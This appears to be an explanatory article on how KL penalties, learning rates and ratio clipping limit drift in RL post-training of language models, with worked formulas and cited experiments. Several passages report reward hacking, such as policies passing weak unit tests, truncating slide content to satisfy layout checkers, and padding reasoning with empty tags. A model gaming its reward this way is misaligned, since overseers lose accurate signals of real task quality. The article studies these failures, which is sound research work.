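# KL penalties, learning rates and ratio clipping as limits on drift in reinforcement learning post-training

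## How reinforcement learning moves a model, and what can hold it back

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text, then post-train it so that people can use it. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It often continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

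Each RL update also changes the probabilities of text unrelated to the task, and over thousands of updates the model can move far from where it began. This movement is called drift. The model has to drift somewhat to learn the task, but drift can also damage it. Developers commonly limit drift with a penalty on divergence from a reference model, a small learning rate, and clipping of probability ratios. The penalty was standard in RL from human feedback (RLHF). Many later recipes for training models to reason and use tools omit it, and researchers disagree about what those recipes lose as a result.

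### One training step

In RL terms, the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The starting model is the policy before the RL run.

In each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and each response gets a score. In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments about which of two answers is better. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example prompt for each. When the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, a reward model has to estimate how clear and helpful the response is, because no program can settle that. When the prompt asks for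 the sum of the primes below 20, a program can check the answer and return a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. Unit tests can check code in the same way.

A raw score means little unless we know how the policy usually does on that prompt, so the next part of the step converts scores into advantages. The advantage of a response (or of a single token) is how much better it did than expected. Finally, the training software updates the weights to raise the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. This is the policy gradient, and most algorithms in use refine it.

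Generating responses is slow, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that naive reuse of a batch often led to destructively large updates. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tracks the ratio between each sampled token's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient. They tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unclipped version averaged −0.39 and the best clipped version 0.82. This is good evidence that unrestrained reuse can ruin a training run,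 but the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so it is rather weak evidence about language models.

PPO estimates advantages with a value model, an extra network roughly the size of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to a math problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

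### The GRPO objective

For a prompt $q$ and a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, the quantity that GRPO maximizes is

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{1}{G\,n_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]
$$

where

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .
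$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the starting model. The inner sum runs over the $n_i$ tokens of response $o_i$.

The clipping range ε appears inside the min. For a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, with ε = 0.2 (the value Schulman and colleagues suggested), a positive advantage makes the objective rise with the token's probability up to 0.12 and stay flat above that. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Clipping applies only when the token's probability has already moved in the direction the advantage favors, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.05 still receives its full gradient. Schulman and colleagues wrote that the clip "removes the incentive"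 to leave the interval, but it does not forbid the policy to leave.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference model. When all responses in a group earn the same reward, the only gradient comes from the penalty, and it pushes the model back toward the reference.

The learning rate η appears nowhere in $J$. It enters when the optimizer applies the gradient, in the simplest form as

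$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).
$$

The learning rate scales the updates from both the reward and the KL penalty, so lowering it slows all of the model's movement without changing which policy the objective ranks highest.

*DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the policy (against $2\times10^{-5}$ for its reward model), a KL coefficient of β = 0.04, and 64 responses per question. It also made only one update per batch. If that update is a single gradient step, the policy is still identical to the sampling policy when the step is taken, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip does nothing. Lambert notes that PPO and GRPO often run this way on language models, though DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. In a recipe with one gradient step per batch and β = 0, the learning rate is the only one of the three controls that still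 limits drift.

### KL divergence

The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from $P$:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\log P(x)-\log Q(x)\big].
$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.8. The divergence of the policy from the starting model is

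$$
0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.376-0.183=0.193\ \text{nats}.
$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the sum to about 0.223 nats. The order therefore matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. The penalty in RL averages over the policy's own samples, which puts the policy first, so it penalizes responses that the policy produces and the reference model would not.

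Per-token divergences add up over a response. An average of 0.01 nats per token would be hard to notice at any single position, but it comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response, and which prompts the developers measured it on.

### Three distances

The word "drift" gets attached to three different gaps, and a control that narrows one of them may do nothing for the others.

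Drift here means the gap between the policy and the starting model, which accumulates over the whole run. Training software estimates it by sampling responses from the policy, computing their log-probabilities under both models, and averaging the difference. Measuring this gap and penalizing it are separate decisions. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with the KL penalty turned off (β = 0). The software still logged the KL divergence, which rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed over about a million episodes.

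The gap between the policy and the sampling policy is much shorter-lived, because it resets with each new batch. Extra gradient steps on the same batch widen it. So does asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the weights, so a batch may come from weights that are several updates old. Ratio clipping acts on this gap. It compares the policy with the sampling policy, which moves forward during the run, and has no term for the starting model. Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty" with a coefficient β, but it has little in common with the RLHF penalty of the same name. Theirs measured divergence from the previous policy, so, like clipping, it limits the size of a step.

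The remaining gap exists even when the weights are identical. Developers generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs round numbers and order their arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases in which even the most probable token differs between the two engines. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the difference in probabilities stays close to zero in a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. The difference has a long tail of large values in mixture-of-experts models. These models route each token through a few of many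 sub-networks, and the large values arise because a tiny numerical difference can change the route.

Yu and colleagues also showed why the mismatch affects uncertain tokens most. If a token's odds are 1.5 times as high in the training engine as in the inference engine, the ratio of its two probabilities is 1.45 when the training engine gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 1.005 when that probability is 0.99. The usual correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by this ratio, capped at a constant. The cap introduces some bias, but without it a few tokens with extreme ratios would dominate the update. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant through training, while the part caused by stale weights changes with the updates.

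| Distance | What widens it | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to starting model | Updates accumulating over the run | KL penalty (β), if the reference is the starting model; learning rate, indirectly |
| Policy to sampling policy | Several gradient steps per batch; stale responses | Ratio clipping (ε); learning rate, through the size of each step |
| Training engine to inference engine | Rounding, software kernels, expert routing | None of the three controls; truncated importance sampling, higher precision, forcing both engines to use the same experts |

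Some frameworks do not fully maintain this separation because they take the denominator of the ratio $\rho$ directly from the inference engine's records. The clip then acts on both the second and third rows of the table, and, as Lambert points out, the ratio already differs from 1 before any learning has happened.

### What is at stake

Drift by itself harms nobody. It matters for what it may do to three properties of the trained model.

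Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes, without a rise in the quality that the score is meant to measure. Reward models can be hacked because they only approximate human judgment, and checkers can be hacked where they leave gaps. In Lambert's example of a Fibonacci exercise, the unit tests try three inputs, so a function that stored those three answers would earn full reward. To detect hacking, researchers need a second score that the run did not optimize, such as human ratings, hidden tests, or a stronger reward model kept out of training. A proxy that keeps climbing while the second score stalls or falls is a sign of hacking, though this comparison can be no more reliable than the second score.

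Diversity is the range of different responses a policy gives to the same prompt. One measure is entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples. In the yes/no example, entropy falls from 0.69 nats in the starting model to 0.50 in the trained policy. Entropy counts differences in wording as well as substance, so researchers studying reasoning also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set, and another always solves half of them and never the rest, the second scores higher at pass@1, 50% to 30%. At pass@10, the first scores about 97% and the second still scores 50%.

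Retained capability is performance on tasks that the run did not target, and forgetting is the loss of that capability. Researchers measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training, so they can detect changes only in the abilities those benchmarks test. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two English math benchmarks, and accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese math benchmark outside the training data, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. That is a fair check on transfer within mathematics, but it could not have revealed a loss in other abilities, such as translation or refusing harmful requests.

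### Three views on the penalty

Some researchers want to keep an explicit penalty on the policy for moving away from the starting model. They see every reward as a proxy that fails somewhere, and the starting model as the best available record of behavior that the reward leaves out.

Researchers who favor dropping the KL penalty argue that it slows learning that a reliable reward could support, and that the other controls are enough to keep a run stable. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training models to solve math problems with tools, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

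Some researchers agree that the policy's drift needs a limit, but think it should not be measured from the starting model. Some reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals, as the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does. Others limit divergence from the policy that generated the samples, and Lambert sees the 2026 recipes for tool-using agents moving in this direction.

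## The case for a penalty toward the starting model

Every training reward is reliable over only some range of responses. A reward model learns from human judgments of text that a particular model wrote, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. A program that checks answers has a narrower form of the same weakness, because it evaluates only a final answer or a test result. The starting model supplies much of what the reward leaves out. It writes grammatical sentences, stays on topic, and has many skills that developers never thought to reward because the model already had them. Supporters of a KL penalty therefore want the policy to move away from the starting model only where the extra reward justifies it.

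Part of the case for a penalty holds even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that expected reward alone is highest when the policy puts all of its probability on the top-scoring response or responses. They call this distribution collapse. For example, the objective favors each step toward a model that answers every request for a story with the same best story, even though that model would be worse. A lower learning rate only delays the collapse, and clipping only limits the size of the steps toward it. An explicit penalty changes the objective so that the best policy lies at a limited distance from the starting model.

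### How the penalty entered language-model training

KL penalties come from control theory, where researchers had used them to keep a controller near its own previous version or near uniformly random behavior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead penalized divergence from a frozen pretrained network. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in a corpus of 30,000 songs, then used RL to make a copy of it follow rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They knew the rules were incomplete and relied on the frozen network for everything else about how a song goes.

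RL corrected most of the faults the rules targeted. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to nearly zero. Jaques and colleagues also trained a version on the rules alone, without the anchor. By the end of training, the frozen network gave that version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, about what random choices among the 38 possible actions would get. The anchored versions stayed above that level through 3 million training steps. This is good evidence that an incomplete reward can erase what a network learned from data. Listeners preferred the anchored melodies to those of the original network, but they did not hear any from the rules-only version, so the experiment does not show how bad those sounded.

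Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. Their reward model $r$ learned from human choices among sampled responses. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, they trained the policy on

$$
R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .
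$$

The researchers wanted the added term to serve three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from settling on a few responses. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style (whether a continuation was happy, for example).

They trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was as the reward. Given the opening of a story, the policy produced the same nonsense in both of the samples they printed, including the words "easily easily easily". When they replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus, they got different nonsense. Encouraging variety was therefore not enough, and the policy needed a model of normal text to stay close to. These are a handful of samples from one artificial task, but the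 failure is clear.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that β was an unreliable way to set the amount of drift. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$
e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K_\beta e_t),\qquad K_\beta=0.1 .
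$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative error, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 14. The relative error is 0.4, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 10.5 nats β would rise by only 0.5%, and below 10 it would fall, which lets the policy move further. Since no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes about 35 updates, and one unusual batch has little effect. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For two summarization tasks, β was fixed, at 0.1 and 0.03.

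Developers choose the amount of drift, and a controller adjusts β to hold the policy there. This version of the penalty limits drift most directly, but it controls only an average over responses and does not determine which changes in behavior make up that drift.

The penalty soon became a standard part of RLHF. Korbak and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's instruction-following model, as examples of its popularity. Lambert notes that InstructGPT's objective also included a pretraining term to repair regressions on public benchmarks, so its developers evidently did not find the penalty enough to retain every capability. The controller mostly fell out of use. Lambert reports that later practice returned to a small fixed β or, in many reasoning recipes, to no penalty.

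### The reward-tilted optimum

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .
$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$
J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} .
$$

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its total, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper distribution:

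$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},
\qquad\text{so that}\qquad
J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .
$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Ziegler and colleagues already used this formula to check their runs. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents whose weights are inaccessible, includes the same proof. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference because it shifts the reference model's probabilities toward high reward.

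Suppose the starting model gives the right answer with probability 0.2, and a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the weight of right answers by $e^{2}\approx 7.39$:

$$
\pi^*(\text{right})=\frac{0.2\times 7.39}{0.2\times 7.39+0.8}\approx 0.65 .
$$

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$, and the probability of a right answer ends above 0.999.

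The formula also limits drift. The optimum scores at least as well on $J$ as the starting model does, so its divergence from the starting model cannot exceed its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 2 nats per response at β = 0.5 and 25 nats at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The learning rate and the clipping range set no comparable limit on where the objective's optimum lies.

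Perhaps the best theoretical argument for keeping at least a small penalty is that it preserves the starting model's preferences among responses that earn the same reward. Suppose a model can reach the right answer with a readable solution or a garbled one, and the starting model writes the readable one three times as often. A checker gives both a reward of 1. The tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio at every positive value of β. With β = 0, every mixture of the two solutions is equally good, and accidents of training can move the policy toward either. This is a precise version of the claim that the starting model holds the qualities that nobody rewarded. However, the argument applies only to the prompts in the training run, and many of the skills worth keeping would show up on other prompts.

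### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as the result of Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, the probabilities before any evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the probabilities after that evidence is included. In the example above, the prior odds of a right answer are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the evidence factor of 7.39 gives odds of about 1.85 to 1, which is the probability of 0.65.

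In this reading, β reflects how much the developers trust the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the safety of models that predict text, describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a weak one as treating the reward as absolute truth. At β = 0.04 the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Hardly any reward model is accurate enough to justify that much confidence, and even a good answer checker may not be.

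The reading is useful in practice because it separates two decisions that RL tends to mix together: what distribution of responses the developers want, and how to train a model to approximate it. A run can fail because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it. Korbak and colleagues concede that the reading offers limited guidance on choices such as the value of β, and that it does not yet explain why reward in RLHF has been observed to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

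They also claimed, more strongly, that RL without the penalty leads to degeneration and that RLHF works because the model stays close to a target distribution. Later experience does not support this as a general rule. Lambert, for example, describes the curves from the unpenalized OLMo-2 run as healthy. A collapsed model maximizes the unpenalized objective, but a run of ordinary length need not reach that point.

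### What a small β leaves unrestrained

The formula that justifies the penalty also shows how weak the penalty can be. The table below applies the formula to a behavior that earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0. The behavior could be giving a right answer or fooling the checker.

| Probability in the starting model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
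|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.9998 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 0.02 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7 in a trillion | 2 in 100 million | 0.07 |

Making a behavior with starting probability $p$ certain requires a KL divergence of at most $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the starting model. For $p=0.2$ that is 1.61 nats, so at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.064 reward units, while the expected reward rises by 0.8. The small β used in reasoning recipes therefore barely restrains behavior that was already common. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy makes even a one-in-a-million behavior nearly certain.

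These figures don't carry over exactly to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, this widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to at least 2 in a group that contains both, so the penalty is weaker relative to the reward. The table is best used as a guide to orders of magnitude.

Two of the founding experiments show anchored models exploiting behavior that was already likely under the prior. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write the formulas of drug-like molecules. A model could exploit the reward by repeating a single letter or producing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for those cases by hand. The anchored model still tended toward simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attributed this partly to the prior, under which carbon was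 already very likely.

In the summarization tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the starting model sometimes copied sentences from the source text, which was an easy way to be accurate. After RL with a penalty, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers liked the results, even compared with human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labelers checked for copying as a shortcut. The penalty worked as designed, since copied sentences are fluent.

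The penalty works much better against text that the starting model would almost never write. The story continuations in that work were 24 tokens long. If the starting model gives every token of some nonsense string a probability of 1 in 50,000, then a policy that always produces that string has a KL divergence of about 260 nats from the starting model. At β = 0.04, the penalty is about 10 reward units, far more than the maximum reward of 1. A small β can therefore rule out gibberish while barely penalizing fluent exploits.

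A bug in the same project illustrates the difference. It reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty continued to hold the model near natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The output was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad", whereas the reversed reward would probably have produced nonsense without the penalty.

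### How closely training follows the formula

Training would reach the optimum if it had unlimited updates and the policy could take any form. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many responses from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, then compared their runs with it. After 2 million episodes, the length of their main experiments, the policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but more training closed most of the gap.

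Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model. They limited it to a few options so they could measure the probabilities directly. In one task the model picked the next of 8 safety tests to run, and in the other it moved among 12 checkpoints in a physics solution. They used the starting probabilities and the rewards to predict how each choice would change over eight rounds of training. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second.

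The policy moved less than the formula predicted, and Song and Zhu had to set the penalty coefficient β to about three times its nominal value to match the data. They attribute the difference to the limited number of updates. They also reset the reference model after each round, which weakens the anchor to the original model over time. The study supports the shape of the tilt in small, closed sets of choices, but it does not test whether the formula predicts drift in open-ended text.

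If a short run stops well before the optimum, the number of updates limits drift alongside β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that, in practice, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping an unpenalized run once its KL reaches a chosen threshold. According to research it cites, the penalty can increase proxy reward at the same KL without increasing true reward. This is a serious objection to using the penalty to protect against reward hacking. But a developer who stops at a KL threshold is still using distance from the starting model to decide how far the policy should go, which supports part of the argument for an anchor.

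### Where the penalty still has support

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes RL training that kept the KL penalty in GRPO but corrected how it estimates divergence. The training mixed reasoning, agent and general tasks. Reasoning and agent tasks used rule-based outcome rewards, while a reward model applied a separate rubric to each general prompt. DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results.

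This fits the Bayesian reading rather well. A math checker deserves more trust than a model scoring prose against a rubric, so it should justify a smaller β. But the report gives no figures for the claim and does not say which domains need a stronger penalty. The claim still supports choosing β by domain over using a single strong penalty for everything.

Lambert makes a similar distinction between RLHF and RLVR. He considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so he sees a smaller role for the penalty as training moves toward verifiable rewards. He also reports that in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version used no penalty (β = 0).

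The most dramatic recent result in favor of a KL term comes from Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*. The paper proposes an alternative to GRPO and tests both on small transformers that have to output a transformed sequence of symbols. The reward arrives only at the end, and only if the whole sequence is correct. With two possible symbols and a length of 8, random guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time. Kaddour ran GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and again without it:

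| Sequence length | Error with the penalty | Error without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | above 95% |

Without the penalty, the error grew during training. When rewards are this rare, most groups contain only failures, so their rewards don't indicate how to change the policy. But if other groups in the batch have already moved the policy, the penalty on the all-failure groups pulls it back. A further test, using larger groups and sequences of length 8, fits this explanation. Removing every group with uniform rewards from the loss raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%.

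This is not direct evidence for a penalty toward the starting model. Kaddour trained the networks from scratch, so they had no pretrained fluency or skills to protect, and the penalty measured divergence from the sampling policy. The penalty helped by making it safer to take several gradient steps on the same batch. Kaddour also trained language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, but the math runs that included a KL penalty used the same one for both methods, so they do not isolate its effect. With a single gradient step per batch, a penalty toward the sampling policy would do nothing, just as clipping does nothing.

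## The case for dropping the penalty

Researchers who set β to zero usually defend that choice for a particular kind of training, without claiming that drift is always harmless. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason, describes the aim of RLHF as aligning a model "without diverging too far from the initial model". It drops the penalty in a different setting, where the model learns to write long solutions to math problems and a program checks the answers.

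Much of the theory behind the penalty is compatible with this position. If β expresses how much developers distrust the reward, they can justify setting it close to zero when they trust the reward fully. The disagreement is mostly about whether checkers deserve that trust and what drawbacks the penalty has.

### Whether a checker stays accurate

Unlike a reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one stays equally accurate throughout a run, even if the reasoning before the answer becomes strange. If only the correctness of the final answer matters, there is therefore no reason to keep the trained model close to the starting model.

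The DAPO team used a checker instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the correct one and −1 otherwise. Programs can misread formulas, so the team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for example, the new answer would be $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 prompts, and the checker is unlikely to make mistakes on them.

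Few tasks allow such clean checks. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, each with its own verifier program. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to inspect their original 14,601 tasks. It labeled 76.4% as having a verifier too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job, 10.9% as leaking the answer or the tests, and only 7.7% as clean. These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels, but they suggest that rewards are often called "verifiable" because a program checks the work, even when the check is unreliable.

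Ivison and colleagues found that training without a KL penalty still improved a 9-billion-parameter model despite these gaps in the checkers. They trained it once on the original tasks and once after repairing or removing the faulty ones. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate benchmark, its score rose from 49.4% to 59.8% with the original tasks and to 65.6% with the repaired set. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose from 20.5% to 27.3% with the original tasks and to 29.6% with the repaired set, though the last two scores are within each other's margin of error.

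Teams that drop the penalty tend to treat reward hacking as a fault in the checker and fix it there. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes RL on slide design. The policy learned to satisfy the layout rules by cutting off overlong content and manipulating the spacing, and the team closed the loopholes in the program that renders and measures the slides. A small β would probably not have prevented this, because it barely restrains exploits that are already fairly likely under the starting model.

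However, fixing one exploit can create another. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the policy sometimes left its reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer, which the format rules allowed. The researchers added a reward for length, and some responses then earned it with extra formatting tags that contained no meaningful reasoning. Developers can't fix exploits they don't notice, but a KL penalty still applies to those exploits, however weakly.

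An accurate checker also doesn't protect qualities it doesn't measure, such as readable reasoning. The DAPO paper reports gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses. It addresses them by changing how the loss weights long responses and by penalizing excessive length. These changes target specific faults, whereas a KL penalty would favor normal text in general. The paper doesn't establish that dropping the penalty caused the gibberish.

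### Whether long reasoning needs distance

The DAPO team says it removed the penalty because, in training for long reasoning, the policy "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the restriction "is not necessary". As written, this argument is weak. The penalty exists to discourage large divergence, so observing such divergence can't show that the penalty is unnecessary.

A better version of the argument is based on response length. At β = 0.04, the limit of 25 nats on the optimal policy's drift applies to the whole response. That allows an average of 0.25 nats per token in a 100-token answer. DAPO lets responses run to 16,384 tokens before it penalizes length, which lowers the average to about 0.0015 nats per token. A model that learns to check its work and try other approaches will probably behave differently on most lines of a solution, and a tight limit on each response leaves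 little room for that.

But the optimum does not require such broad changes, because the divergence needed to make a behavior certain depends on how likely it was at the start, whatever the length of the response. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the cost is at most

$$
\ln(1000)\approx 6.9\ \text{nats},\qquad 0.04\times 6.9\approx 0.28\ \text{reward units},
$$

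against a gain in reward of almost 1. In principle, then, the penalized objective still favors a policy that always solves the problem.

Gradient updates don't move the model directly to that policy. They raise the probability of sampled tokens and also change many related behaviors, some of which have nothing to do with success, and the penalty opposes all of these changes. The argument from long reasoning therefore works best as a claim about the speed and path of training. The GLM-5 team, for example, said they removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement", but they did not say how much faster it became.

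### What the reference model costs

To compute the penalty, the training software must run every sampled response through the reference model as well as the policy. This requires a second set of weights in memory and an additional forward pass, the computation that turns text into token probabilities. At two bytes per weight, a frozen copy of a 744-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 terabytes. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, the extra forward pass adds about a third to the total for a single training pass.

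Large teams care about such overheads. For agent training, the GLM-5 team stopped recomputing the sampling policy's probabilities and reused those the inference engine had recorded, partly to avoid another forward pass.

Still, dropping the penalty may save little time. The DAPO team noted that the slowest long responses typically dominate generation time, and a forward pass over finished text takes far less time than generating that text one token at a time. Keeping the penalty also doesn't always require a second copy of the model in memory. In a run on grade-school math problems, Kaddour combined a KL penalty of 0.001 with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Switching off those matrices recovers the starting model, which is already in memory.

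Dropping the reference model also removes the usual way to measure drift. Lambert still logged the KL divergence in the unpenalized OLMo-2 run, which requires the same forward pass through the reference model as the penalty. A team could avoid most of that computation by measuring drift on a small sample every few hundred steps, so saving compute doesn't justify training without any measure of drift.

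### Whether small steps are enough

Supporters of β = 0 can also argue that the penalty is redundant because the rest of the algorithm already limits drift. If each update is small and each batch comes from a recent version of the policy, the policy should move away from the starting model slowly even without the penalty.

Early support came from RL against reward models, where one would expect the penalty to matter most. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared a proxy reward model with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. Across different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. This supports the argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the penalty changes little compared with stopping early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set it to zero in their other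 RL experiments.

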